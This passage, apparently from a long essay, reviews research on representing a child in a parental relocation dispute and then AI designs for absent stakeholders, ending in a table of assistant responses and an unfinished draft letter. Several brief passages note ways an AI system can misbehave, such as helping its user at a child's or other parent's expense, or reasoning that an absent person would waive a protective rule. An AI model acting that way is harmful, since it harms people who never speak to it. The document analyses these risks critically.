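Only the 1.40 is statistically significant, and it mostly concerns older children, because Washington courts tended to appoint lawyers early for teenagers. Training had no significant effect in either state on how often children changed placement or went to live with relatives. But the trial could not reliably detect small effects, and about half of the children were still in care when it ended. A rough pooling of the two states' three-year figures gives a rate about 17% higher with trained lawyers, but the 95% range runs from 3% lower to 40% higher, which is compatible with a useful effect or none.

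The lawyers' own reports of their work don't explain the pattern very well. Trained lawyers in Georgia said they met the child more often, contacted more people and spent more time on the case, yet their clients' results didn't clearly improve. Trained lawyers in Washington reported fewer changes. They spoke to foster parents more, spent longer on the theory of the case and tried more often to settle it. Orlebeke and colleagues tested 49 opinions and behaviours, so a few differences would probably have appeared by chance.

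Washington's lawyers took instructions from the child, while Georgia's did a mixture of client-directed and best-interests work. That difference may not explain the Washington result, because Washington's lawyers had also volunteered for the training and attended far more of the coaching, whereas judges had enrolled Georgia's. Training may even have made Washington's lawyers less likely to argue for what the child wanted, though the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). Training did not change how often the court's order matched the child's goals in either state.

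The same programme ran a randomised trial in Flint, Michigan, of teams that pair a lawyer with a social worker. QIC-ChildRep's *QIC Empirical Research & Policy Recommendations* describes substantial benefits for the child, the family and the government.

None of this is easy to apply to the relocation case. Leaving foster care sooner is usually good for a child, because foster care is supposed to be temporary. The eight-year-old already has two lasting homes, so researchers have no comparable outcome to measure whether the child's lawyer helped.

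### Lawyers in disputes between parents

Australia's Independent Children's Lawyers are closer to the relocation case. *Independent Children's Lawyers Study* (Kaspiew, Carson and colleagues, 2014) lists relocation among the kinds of case in which courts appoint them, and examines whether they improve outcomes for children. Courts appointed these lawyers in about a fifth of parenting applications in 2004–05 and about a third in 2008–09, according to the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *The role and efficacy of Independent Children's Lawyers*.

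The study relied mainly on surveys of professionals and interviews with parents and children. Professionals tended to value the lawyers for gathering evidence and keeping the case moving. Many children had expected to see more of their lawyer. The duty to meet the child, which took effect in 2024, addresses that complaint.

Surveys and interviews can't show how the same children would have fared without a lawyer. Comparing court files wouldn't show this either, because judges appoint these lawyers in difficult cases. If judges choose the hardest third of cases, children with a lawyer could do worse on average than children without one, even if every lawyer helped. To measure the effect, a court would have to appoint lawyers at random in cases where the judge was unsure whether the child needed one.

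### Two ways to bring a child into mediation

In *child-focused* mediation, parents hear about children in general. In *child-inclusive* mediation, a specialist also interviews their own child and reports back.

The parents in the relocation case could try a child-focused or a child-inclusive session. In a child-focused session, someone would explain what conflict does to children, ask both parents to describe their eight-year-old, and help them think about how a child of that age might take the move. In a child-inclusive session, a specialist would first spend an hour or so with the child, talking, drawing or playing, but isn't supposed to ask the child to choose a home. The specialist and the child would agree on what to tell the parents, which might be that the child is less worried about the new school than about leaving one of them alone.

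*Child-Focused and Child-Inclusive Divorce Mediation* (McIntosh, Wells and colleagues, 2008) compared the two methods among families using mediation services in Canberra, Melbourne and Adelaide. Jennifer McIntosh's paper for the Australian Institute of Family Studies, *Child inclusion as a principle and as evidence-based practice*, gives the sample as 142 families with 364 children, 193 of whom took part in the research. The researchers collected data before mediation and 3 and 12 months after it. At 12 months, 83% of the parents and 75% of the children remained in the study.

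The services assigned each family a method according to the month it arrived. Parents therefore couldn't choose their method, but anything else that changed at the services between the two periods could look like an effect of the method. Families also agreed to join the study only after the service had allocated them. The child-inclusive group got an extra professional and about an hour more with the parents, on top of the time with the children. McIntosh both developed the child-inclusive model and evaluated it.

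Ballard, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Child-Informed Mediation*, fixed several of these problems at a university clinic in Indiana that mainly serves low-income families. They assigned cases at random and added a group that had ordinary mediation. They also sent a child specialist to the parents in both new methods, so that both groups of parents got about the same extra attention. The mediators were nearly all law students, and most of the specialists were psychology students.

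The Indiana trial's main weakness is its small size. Of the 69 cases it analysed, 22 had ordinary mediation, 34 had child-focused mediation and 13 had child-inclusive mediation. The main analysis compared the last two groups combined with the first. It can therefore show whether talking to parents about children has an effect, but it provides much weaker evidence on whether interviewing their own child adds to that effect.

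The children's ages make that second comparison even harder. The researchers didn't interview children under five, so families with only very young children could get ordinary or child-focused mediation but not child-inclusive mediation. Of the 35 families originally assigned to child-focused mediation, only 9 had a child old enough to interview. A fair test would compare those 9 with the 14 assigned to child-inclusive mediation, but these groups are too small to show anything but a very large effect.

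### What the parents agreed

Hearing about children during mediation didn't make parents in Indiana more likely to settle. They reached at least a partial agreement in 86% of ordinary mediations and 81% of child-focused and child-inclusive ones combined. With so few cases, the true rate for the combined group could plausibly be anywhere from 24 percentage points lower than for ordinary mediation to 13 points higher. Parents weren't significantly more satisfied either. Negotiations also took longer, averaging 4.6 hours in ordinary mediation, 6.4 in child-focused and 8.1 in child-inclusive.

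Parents who had heard from a specialist did say they had learned more. Among mothers, 67% reported learning something helpful, compared with 35% in ordinary mediation. Among fathers, 55% did, compared with 24%. Their agreements also gave more weekday and overnight time to the parent the child didn't mainly live with, and more often included plans for how the parents would communicate and promises not to insult each other. The amount of child support did not differ, and provisions for safety or counselling were rare in every group.

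Ballard and colleagues also had coders rate how well each agreement would help the child adjust, and agreements from the new methods scored higher. But the coders looked for things like low conflict and frequent contact between young children and both parents, which the specialists had often just recommended to the parents. The higher scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, because they may partly reflect parents writing down what they had been told.

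It isn't even clear whether an increase or a decrease in parenting time would be good. In Indiana, the researchers counted more time with the second parent as promising. In Australia, fathers in the child-focused group at first won more overnight time, then lost some of it over the year, often through litigation. Fathers in the child-inclusive group tended to keep the overnight time they had and were happier with it, which McIntosh calls more developmentally appropriate. The two studies compared different things, so they don't contradict each other. But an extra night a week can't count as a benefit in itself, and custody judges can't reliably tell whether it helps a particular child.

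The Indiana comparison of child-focused and child-inclusive agreements found few differences. Child-inclusive agreements did contain more reasons that referred to the child, and mediators said the specialist's information came up more often in the negotiations that followed. Mediators also thought child-inclusive mediation suited their cases best, though they knew which method they were using.

*Outcomes of child-inclusive mediation*, a small Australian interview study, found no advantage for the parents' relationship from including children. It covered 14 parents whose children had taken part in mediation and 19 whose children hadn't, all at community centres in areas with low to average incomes. Both groups described benefits from mediating. The study is too small to rule out an effect, but it is a useful check on the more enthusiastic reports because these parents were using an ordinary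 public service.

### Whether they went back to court

McIntosh and colleagues found that child-inclusive parents, whose children were interviewed, were half as likely as child-focused parents to start a new case about parenting in the following year. The figure is based on the parents' own reports. McIntosh's paper for the Australian Institute of Family Studies limits the finding to families who hadn't been to court before.

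Rudd, Ogle and colleagues (2015), in *Child-Informed Mediation Study Follow-Up*, checked court records for 47 of the Indiana families. They left out unmarried parents, whose records were confidential, and counted only court activity that seemed to involve conflict. These are the averages per family in the year after the parents had resolved the issues they brought to mediation:

| | Ordinary (13 families) | Child-focused (23) | Child-inclusive (11) |
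|---|---|---|---|
| Motions | 4.54 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| Hearings | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Orders | 2.31 | 1.43 | 0.36 |

The averages fall from left to right, but the difference between ordinary mediation and the two new methods combined wasn't statistically significant. The number of motions in the ordinary group had a standard deviation of almost 12, so one or two very litigious families probably filed most of them.

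Rudd and colleagues found significant differences between child-focused and child-inclusive families on all three measures, but they used one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the expected direction. On a conventional two-tailed test, the difference in hearings would not be significant. The child-inclusive group had only one hearing among 11 families, so one angry parent could have changed the result. Age also remains a problem, because most of the families assigned to child-focused mediation had only children under five. Parents of a toddler have many more years of arrangements to argue about, and a schedule that suits a two-year-old soon needs changing.

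Still, two studies in different countries had results in the same direction, and the Indiana records don't depend on anyone's memory. A report from the child seems more likely than not to reduce later litigation among parents who are willing to hear one. I put less weight on the size of the reduction.

Fewer motions don't always mean less conflict. A parent may stop filing because the arrangement works or because they have run out of money. In the relocation case, the parent who stays behind might stop filing because the child has already moved.

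### Whether the children were better off

Neither study shows that interviewing a child improves that child's mental health compared with giving the parents general information. The Indiana researchers tried to interview families later but didn't have the money to find enough of them, so their evidence covers only agreements and court records.

The Australian study did measure children's wellbeing. When families arrived, about a third of the children aged 5 to 16 had psychological symptoms in the clinical range, according to their parents. A year later the figure was 21%, compared with about 15% in the general population. Conflict between the parents fell in both groups, and the children noticed. But the study had no group that received neither method, and families tend to seek mediation when things are at their worst, so some of the children would have improved anyway.

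The advantages specific to child-inclusive mediation mostly concerned relationships. Children felt closer to their fathers, found them more emotionally available, and were more content with their living arrangements. Relationships with mothers held steady or improved. These are part of a child's welfare, and the children reported many of them directly. McIntosh and colleagues also describe effects on psychological wellbeing, but they report the improvement in overall mental health for the children as a whole, not as a difference between the methods.

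Four years later, children in the child-inclusive group reported less conflict between their parents and felt less caught in the middle, according to Ballard and colleagues' summary of the follow-up. Across both groups, the child had no contact with the parent living elsewhere in only 10% of families, compared with 28% nationally. The national comparison is weak because parents who agree to mediate and pass a screening interview aren't typical of separated parents.

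For children too young to interview, better information for the parents may be the only option. In *Young Children in Divorce and Separation*, McIntosh and Tan (2017) tested a mediation-based programme for parents disputing the care of a child under five. The comparison group had mediation plus reading material. In this pilot of 33 cases, 9 of 16 outcomes for parents and children were significantly better with the programme, and the other 7 did not differ significantly. The result suggests that guided discussion can help parents in ways that reading material does not.

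### What being asked costs the child

An interview can also do harm. McIntosh illustrates this with a composite of cases that practitioners had brought to her for supervision. Eric is nine, and his father wants to increase his time with Eric from three nights a fortnight to eight. An untrained interviewer asks Eric to draw his family, and presses on when he says he isn't good at drawing. She tells him that their talk is private, but then says she will tell his parents what he wants them to do. When she asks what his parents fight about, he says, "About me," but she misses the significance of his answer and moves on.

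Eric could leave believing that he causes the fights and now has to settle them. McIntosh's safeguards are meant to prevent this. The parents and the child must all consent, the specialist takes the child's history first, and nobody asks the child to decide. She also warns against having the child in the room for the feedback and against letting parents watch the interview through a one-way screen. For relocation disputes, she recommends a specialist with a postgraduate qualification and at least three years of supervised clinical work with children and families.

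It is much less clear how often interviews do harm. In an early evaluation of a similar programme at the Family Court of Australia, none of 49 parents raised concerns about the interview's effect on their child, and 44% called the feedback the most influential part of the court process. But parents may not know how their child felt about the interview, and a child anxious to please both parents has a reason not to tell them.

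The Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Children and young people in separated families* (2018) drew on interviews with 61 people aged 10 to 17 and concluded that the wider system can be as stressful for them as for their parents. Many wanted adults to listen to them more, so being left out is a burden too, though interview studies tend to miss children who would rather not be asked. The Institute also interviewed 47 of their parents, nearly all of whom had used lawyers, so these families had been through much more than a typical private settlement.

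Parents' reluctance limits the method as well. In Indiana, about two thirds of eligible families with only young children joined the trial, compared with only about a third of those with a child aged five or over. In 22 cases parents refused because they didn't want to involve their children. Some were presumably protecting the child, and others may have feared what the child would say. The favourable results come from parents who agreed to take part, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a court ordered the rest to do so.

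### A general reminder or news of the actual child

General information seems enough to change what parents write down. Of the 38 agreements that Indiana parents reached with one of the two new methods, 27 came from families whose child no specialist had interviewed. But in those families, a specialist had read the case file, asked both parents about their child, and spent well over an hour discussing what research on divorce might mean for them. A one-sentence reminder to think of the children, addressed to one parent at the end of a draft letter, is a much smaller intervention, and none of these studies tested anything like it.

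Information from the child can correct a mistake both parents share, which general information about children can't do. If the parents agree that their eight-year-old is worried about changing schools, a talk about how children cope with new schools won't correct them. A specialist who speaks with the child may find that the child is worried instead about the parent who would be left behind. The parents could then plan for that, perhaps by scheduling regular calls and making sure the child knows a grandparent will visit. This argument is stronger than the statistical evidence for child-inclusive mediation and doesn't depend on it.

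The method also works because the specialist has no stake in the outcome, the child has agreed to what the parents will hear, and both parents hear it. McIntosh thinks this mattered especially to fathers, who no longer had to rely on the mother's account of how the child felt. None of these conditions is met when a parent tells an adviser "she says she wants to move." The remark may be accurate and worth asking about, but it is one parent's evidence. Sending that parent home to question the child further would repeat Eric's interview with a less neutral interviewer.

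## Ways to represent people who are not using the assistant

An assistant advising one parent can't send a specialist to talk to the child, as a court can, so it needs another way to take account of people it will never hear from. AI researchers have suggested several, and family courts have already tried something like most of them.

### Counting everyone's welfare

The most direct approach is to build an assistant that tries to benefit everyone its advice affects. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) worked out some of the mathematics in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, a machine acts for a person whose goals it must learn from that person's behaviour. In the multi-principal version, the machine serves several people who want different things. It estimates each person's payoffs from their behaviour, combines them into one score, and chooses the action that scores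 highest. The score could be the sum of everyone's payoffs or the payoff of whoever does worst.

Suppose an assistant could choose between three outcomes in the relocation case. The child could move, stay, or move but spend most of the summer with the other parent and see them every month at the moving parent's expense. In one version of the model, every person's payoffs add up to 1. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

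| | Move | Move with long summers | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving parent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Other parent | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Child | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Moving with long summers has the highest total, but the child's payoffs are a guess. If they are really 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, staying wins by 1.4 to 1.0. A custody judge also has to guess what each outcome would mean for the child. Making each person's payoffs add up to 1 also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a child who would be devastated by the wrong outcome counts for no more than an adult who would be mildly disappointed.

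People also have reasons to mislead the machine. If the other parent behaves as though only staying has any value, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 1, staying wins by 1.4 to 0.9. Fickinger and colleagues adapted a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to prevent. They considered cases where people care little about their own behaviour while the machine is learning compared with what it does later. In these cases, leaving aside systems that use chance, everyone can have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if one person decides or there are only two possible outcomes. Limiting the choice to moving or staying would rule out the long summers, and a simple vote between the two would ignore how much each person cares.

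The suggested remedy is to make people lose something if they misrepresent their preferences. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that people reveal their preferences if they earn enough of their reward through their own actions before the machine takes over. Custody rules based on past care work similarly, because it is hard for a parent to fake eight years of looking after a child.

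Learning from behaviour doesn't help much with the child, who has never chosen a home or a school. It doesn't help much with the other parent either, because the assistant in the relocation case sees only what the moving parent types.

The developer would decide how to combine the payoffs. If it did so secretly, users who found out would stop being candid, and if it did so openly, some would choose a different product. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that building AI to maximise everyone's combined preferences would go against the incentives of every developer capable of it. Some current products are moving in the opposite direction. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, study how to keep agents that phone companies to negotiate a user's bills loyal when the person they call pressures or flatters them. That seems sensible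 for a phone bill, but in a custody dispute, greater loyalty to the user doesn't help the child.

### A model that speaks for the child

An assistant could instead ask a second model to play the child and object to the draft letter before the parent sees it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a version of this for training AI systems. Several AI debaters would each represent a different stakeholder, and a committee of people would accept or reject the bargain they reached.

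Substituted judgment by machine depends on how well a model can predict one particular person. Researchers call a model built to do this a digital twin. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a twin as built from one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would.

The results so far are discouraging. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins given rich data about a person predicted that person's answers with an accuracy of 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, which wasn't significantly worse. Random answers scored 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The twins with rich data may therefore have relied mostly on what people of a similar age and background tend to say.

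Even a perfect twin couldn't match all of a person's answers, since people don't always give the same answer twice. *Synthetic Personalities* describes one way to allow for this, which is to divide the twin's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeats two weeks later. If a twin matches 68% of an adult's answers and the adult repeats 80% of them, the twin scores 0.85. But this adjustment can make a twin of an inconsistent person look more accurate than it is. An eight-year-old whose answers depend on which parent is in the next room could easily repeat only 50% of them. A twin that matches 45% of that child's answers would score 0.9 while being wrong more than half the time.

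*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average. Because most people are fairly average, such predictions can have a low average error without any insight into the individual. GPT-4 did best, but only for some traits. It is several generations old, so newer models may do better. An assistant would still have less information than these twins, which were based on people's own words or answers. It would have only one parent's description of the child, so its simulation of the child would probably share that parent's blind spots.

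Guggenheim's objection to best-interests representatives also applies, because the model's values would influence the outcome in the child's name. Human representatives' values vary from one appointment to the next, but a single widely used model would apply much the same values to every child's case. If the model leans slightly towards stability, it will produce arguments against a move for thousands of families, and comparing those families won't reveal the lean because they all had the same advocate.

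Such a model has no new information about this child and can't report the child's wishes. If it writes "I don't want to leave my best friend", it presents its own judgment as the child's words. It can safely use general knowledge about children to suggest good questions for the parent, such as who the child's friends are, what the child does with the other parent, and whether anyone has noticed a change since the separation. The parent can then answer from what they know of the child, or realise that they don't know.

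### Rules that everyone could accept

Another approach is to ask which rules people would accept if they didn't know whether they would be the moving parent, the other parent or the child. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. In the relocation case, they might choose the default described earlier, under which an assistant would help with an honest request but not with enrolling the child in a new school before the other parent or a court agreed. They would probably keep the exception for violence, since any of them might be the parent or child escaping it.

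Levine and colleagues start by asking what everyone affected would agree to if they knew their own interests and could bargain with perfect information and unlimited time. One way to define the answer comes from the mathematician John Nash. Each person's gain is measured against what would happen without an agreement, and the chosen plan is the one with the largest product of these gains, provided that nobody loses.

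In the relocation case, suppose the move has a 60% chance of going well for the child. On the earlier figures, staying is then worth 55 to the child, moving 54, and moving with long summers 58. Suppose also that a court would allow the ordinary move half the time, and that the court fight would lower the child's score by 6 points and each parent's by 2.

| | Child | Moving parent | Other parent |
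|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Move | 54 | 10 | −5 |
| Move with long summers | 58 | 8 | −3 |
| Court fight | 48.5 | 3 | −4.5 |

If the alternative to an agreement is a court fight, moving with long summers leaves the child 9.5 points better off, the moving parent 5 and the other parent 1.5. It is the only plan that benefits all three. Staying leaves the moving parent 3 points worse off than fighting, and the ordinary move leaves the other parent half a point worse off. But if the alternative is the present arrangement, the long-summers plan leaves the other parent 3 points worse off, and they would refuse it. The result therefore depends on what happens if nobody agrees, and a custody presumption influences real bargaining by changing that.

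Nash's method has an advantage over adding up welfare because it needs no common scale. If the child's units were half the size, every product would double and the ranking wouldn't change. Levine and colleagues lose some of this advantage in their full formula, which subtracts from the product a penalty for the effort of working out the answer. That subtraction only makes sense if the penalty and the product are in the same units.

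Simulating a negotiation for every request would be slow and expensive. In an approach called resource-rational contractualism, an AI system follows simple rules in ordinary cases and simulates the bargain when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. On this view, many everyday rules are stored results of earlier bargains. For example, "don't use other people's things without asking" saves everyone from negotiating each time.

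To test this, they wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the easy half, following the usual rule and simulating a bargain led to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone. In one case, the agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody could reach. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. Models told to choose between the methods fell in between, with high accuracy on the easy cases and less text.

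Levine and colleagues labeled the correct answers using the same bargaining ideal, so the near-perfect scores show that models can apply the method, but not that it gives good advice.

Another difference from custody is that the hard cases reward a model for deciding that an absent person would agree to break a rule that protects them. In a custody dispute, a parent's one-sided account can make almost any agreement look likely. If the parent writes that the other one "barely bothers to visit", a model might infer that the other parent wouldn't mind an early enrolment, and then help with what the rule was meant to prevent. It would be safer to let simulated bargaining add protections for absent people but never remove them, so that only the other parent or a court could waive the rule.

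Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely less on simulation. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, ideally negotiated by the people it affects. In their view, a good assistant admits that it doesn't fully know what the user values and leaves hard choices to the user. It might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person out of anger, or refuse to harm others directly. An assistant can follow a few such standards without working out everyone's preferences, just as a court can apply a custody presumption without conducting an open inquiry.

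They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a way to rank every possible outcome. The long fight over custody presumptions suggests that even norms can be hard to agree on, and whichever rule won wouldn't fit some children. A child also can't bargain in any ordinary sense, so an adult has to say what the child would accept, and that adult may be no better at it than a best-interests representative.

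### Bringing the other person in

All three approaches involve guessing about people who could sometimes speak for themselves, and asking them is usually more accurate. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents the team's tool for couples who have argued by text message, cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after getting that person's perspective directly, but not after being told to imagine it.

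The software turns a couple's real messages into a short cartoon scene. It keeps the messages word for word, but an AI model adds thought bubbles with its guesses about what each person was feeling. Each partner privately corrects the guesses about themselves and then the guesses about the other. Once both have finished, they watch the scene together and compare their versions. One woman had taken "let's cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, but her partner had meant a short break to collect himself.

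Ten couples tried ASIDE on arguments more than a week old. On seven-point scales, participants' median concern for their partner rose from 5.83 to 6.33, and their median confidence that they understood the partner's perspective rose from 4.17 to 5.33. Both changes were statistically significant. Their median tendency to consider the partner's perspective rose from 5.00 to 5.75, just short of statistical significance. There was no control group, so spending an hour thinking about the argument might have produced the same changes. The researchers also didn't measure whether people understood their partners better, and more confidence without more accuracy could make a dispute worse. Participants left 69% of the AI's guesses about their partner unchanged, although they later saw the partner's own version beside the AI's guesses.

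Before building ASIDE, the team interviewed 14 people who had used AI after an argument with a partner. One said that her partner's AI had made the conflict worse after hearing only his side. She warned that separate consultations lead to "two AIs analyzing the conflict rather than two people understanding each other". Parents who each ask an assistant for custody advice are in a similar position.

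An AI could also mediate during the dispute. Hale and Gratch (2026) tested this in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, using an invented quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund, the seller refused, and each had left the other a bad review. People played the 164 sellers, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator.

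| | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The AI mediator did seem to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before it spoke to 0.18 just after, with no significant fall in the other two groups. But another AI model scored the emotions, and its ratings of fear and sadness barely matched those of human readers.

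The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Weaker evidence suggested that it also helped the two sides gain more in total when they cared about different things (p = 0.056). These results are good for people disputing a jersey, but Hale and Gratch measure success only by the points of the two people bargaining. If parents bargained like the players in the ultimatum game, a mediator that was better at finding deals could be worse for the child.

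In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 participants negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In one group, after a pair had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted, as they did 87% of the time. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final deal 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who kept their original one. The revisions seldom changed the price and mostly added terms that the pair hadn't thought to include.

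Negotiators can share information more safely after they reach a first deal. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is undecided, because the seller could charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can mention the deadline and the go-between can propose a quick handover. Earlier software was much less successful at revising deals. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. The older systems made people reopen the negotiation themselves, whereas GPT-4.1 drafted the revision for them.

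Separating parents might use a go-between like this once they have settled where the child will live. The other parent could reveal that the child is being bullied, and the moving parent could admit to being willing to pay for the train. But a custody agreement is less final than a sale. Either parent may go back to court years later, so an admission could harm the parent who made it unless the law kept it confidential. The revised deal also has to satisfy only the two adults. A developer could require it to benefit the child as well, but the go-between would then need to know what is good for the child.

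These tools can't help people who are unable or unwilling to take part, and could endanger some who do. Zhang and colleagues excluded couples with partner violence or severe psychological distress, and ended a session if either person withdrew. A parent hiding from an abuser shouldn't receive an invitation to watch a cartoon of the relationship. An eight-year-old shouldn't have to correct thought bubbles about a parental fight, and the trials of child-inclusive mediation were right to have a specialist speak with the children. In an ordinary relocation dispute, the most likely failure is that the other parent refuses to take part.

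### A say in the developer's rules

Before releasing an assistant, a developer can consult some of the people it will affect, though not every child whose parent asks for help with a letter. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can therefore be misaligned by favouring the user at other people's expense. On that view, people who never use the assistant have a claim to influence how it behaves. Parents who have been through relocation disputes, adults whose parents fought over them, and domestic violence organisations could help write the rules, rate sample replies or audit the finished product.

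Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when developers train a model on many people's ratings of its replies, the majority can outvote those whom a reply would harm. They suggest choosing raters who are directly affected, partly because these people often know more about the harm. When raters seriously disagree, a developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

Suppose ten people rate a court statement that lists every visit the other parent missed and leaves out the reasons. Eight approve, and two who lived through custody fights as children object strongly. A majority vote allows the statement, but a rule that follows the strongest objection rejects it. The second rule could also block a fair letter proposing to move a child 400 km from a parent, since somebody will strongly object to almost any such proposal.

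Unlike a digital twin, this kind of consultation needs no data about the particular child. It can address questions of value that research on children can't settle, such as how far an assistant should go in helping one parent attack the other, but it can't show whether this eight-year-old should move. The developer also decides whom to invite and whether to follow their advice. A company that consulted both fathers' groups and women's groups might do what many legislators have done and write a rule vague enough to avoid objections from either side.

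Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, note that guidance from the OECD and the American standards institute NIST covers people affected by AI as well as those who use it. The EU's AI Act provides for an assessment of the effects on them in certain high-risk uses, though a parent's ordinary conversation with a chatbot probably isn't one. Chen and colleagues think these broad categories miss important details, such as whose information an assistant is using and whose instructions it should follow at a given moment.

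Their review, which covers research up to September 2026, identified 118 examples in 58 studies of risks that arise when an assistant designed for one user involves other people. Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of these risks (27%). They had proposed a response to another 70 (59%) without building or testing it, and had none for the remaining 16 (14%). These counts don't measure how often people are harmed.

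Most of the examples involve several people who use or deal with the assistant directly. For people who don't, the tested protections mainly limit what the assistant records or shares. One filters out bystanders' voices. Another crops camera images and asks the user to confirm before sending them to a company's servers. Other systems check who will receive personal information, and why, before disclosing it.

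Protections like these might stop an assistant from mentioning the child's medical history in an email to a new landlord, but they wouldn't stop it from writing a persuasive letter that ends the child's weekly visits. The review describes no tested protection against advice that serves the user well but harms someone else. This is partly because the review covers cases where other people enter an assistant's operation, which excludes most research on sycophancy.

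Protecting an absent person's privacy can also conflict with their other interests. An assistant can weigh the child's needs better if it knows about the panic attacks and the half-sibling. But Chen and colleagues describe research showing that an agent with access to someone's messages, email and calendar can combine scattered details into sensitive conclusions about friends and relatives. A parent could use the same ability to build a case against the other parent. The people a developer consults would have to say how much an assistant should learn about a child who hasn't agreed to it.

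### The five proposals in the relocation case

| Proposal | What the assistant would do | What it needs to know | Who controls it | Likeliest failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's welfare | Choose the plan with the best combined score | What both parents and the child stand to gain or lose | The developer, who decides how to combine the payoffs | It guesses the child's interests wrongly | Theorems and simulations |
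| Have a model speak for the child | Test the letter against the child's predicted objections | What this child thinks, ideally in the child's own words | The developer, and the parent who describes the child | It describes a typical eight-year-old | Rich personal data barely improved predictions of adults' answers |
| Follow rules everyone could accept | Help with an honest request, but not with enrolling the child early | The present arrangement, and whether anyone is in danger | Whoever writes the rules | It misses violence, or the rule doesn't fit the child | A test on cases that the researchers labelled themselves |
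| Bring in the other parent | Hear both accounts and suggest terms | What each parent will say in confidence | Both parents, since either can refuse | The other parent refuses, or the deal suits only the adults | Small or artificial studies, none about custody |
| Give affected groups a say | Follow rules that parents and young people helped to write and check | What people in similar disputes have experienced | The developer, who chooses whom to consult | The best-organised groups dominate, or the developer ignores the advice | Mostly argument; tested protections for non-users mainly concern privacy |

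## Choosing a response, from asking a question to declining

Whichever of these proposals a developer adopts, the assistant still has to answer the parent who is typing. It can do more than help or refuse, and most of its options leave the user free to decide. This table starts with the response that limits the user least:

| Response | What justifies it | Example in the relocation case |
|---|---|---|
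| Ask about the absent person | The answer could change the advice | Asking what the child does on the weekly visits |
| State a likely effect | The effect follows from the plan itself or from good research | Pointing out that weekly visits can't continue at 400 km |
| Offer a less harmful route | It would get the user most of what they want | Proposing long summers with the other parent |
| Suggest mediation or a child specialist | Both parents can take part safely, and one of them can't settle the matter alone | Asking a specialist to find out what worries the child |
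| Decline one part | The user's own words show that this part is dishonest or likely to do serious harm | Leaving an invented fear out of a court statement |
| Decline altogether | The aim is to hurt someone, or no harmless part remains | Refusing to help track the other parent's phone |
| Tell someone outside | Credible evidence points to grave physical danger, and someone can safely reduce it | Passing on a threat to kill the other parent |

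An adviser doesn't have to try these responses in order. If a parent asks for a forged school report, the adviser should immediately refuse that part, because forgery is wrong however little harm it does. Most other choices depend on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Let q be the chance that the adviser's worry is right, B the harm the response would prevent if it is right, and K the harm the response would do if it is wrong. If everyone's welfare counts equally, the response is worthwhile when qB > (1 − q)K, or q > K/(K + B).

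A question that takes ten seconds to answer might have a K of 0.1. If it could prevent 5 points of harm, it is worth asking when the chance of a problem is above about 2%. Refusing to help with the move at all might have a K of 10, because the parent could lose the job. If a justified refusal would spare the child 6 points of harm, the adviser would have to be more than 62.5% sure that refusing is justified, and an adviser can rarely be that sure from one parent's account.

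Suggesting mediation can send a frightened parent to negotiate with the person they fear. In England a parent normally has to attend a meeting about mediation before applying to court, though evidence of domestic abuse is one ground for exemption. The Family Mediation Council's *Standards for all Registered Mediators* lists a toolkit for screening cases. The toolkit is meant to help mediators judge whether mediation is suitable, according to the Council's *Approved Minutes FMSB Meeting 14.1.26* (2026). An assistant can't do that screening from one parent's account, but it can ask whether either parent fears the other before it suggests a mediator.

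An adviser who holds back should also say so. If an assistant quietly weakens a letter, the parent sends it believing it is the best available.

### A proposal to move

The parent asks for a letter proposing the move to the other parent. A good reply might be:

> Before you send anything, are you or your child afraid of the other parent, and are there any court orders? If either of you is afraid, I'd hold off on sending this.
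>
> If not, here's a draft:
>
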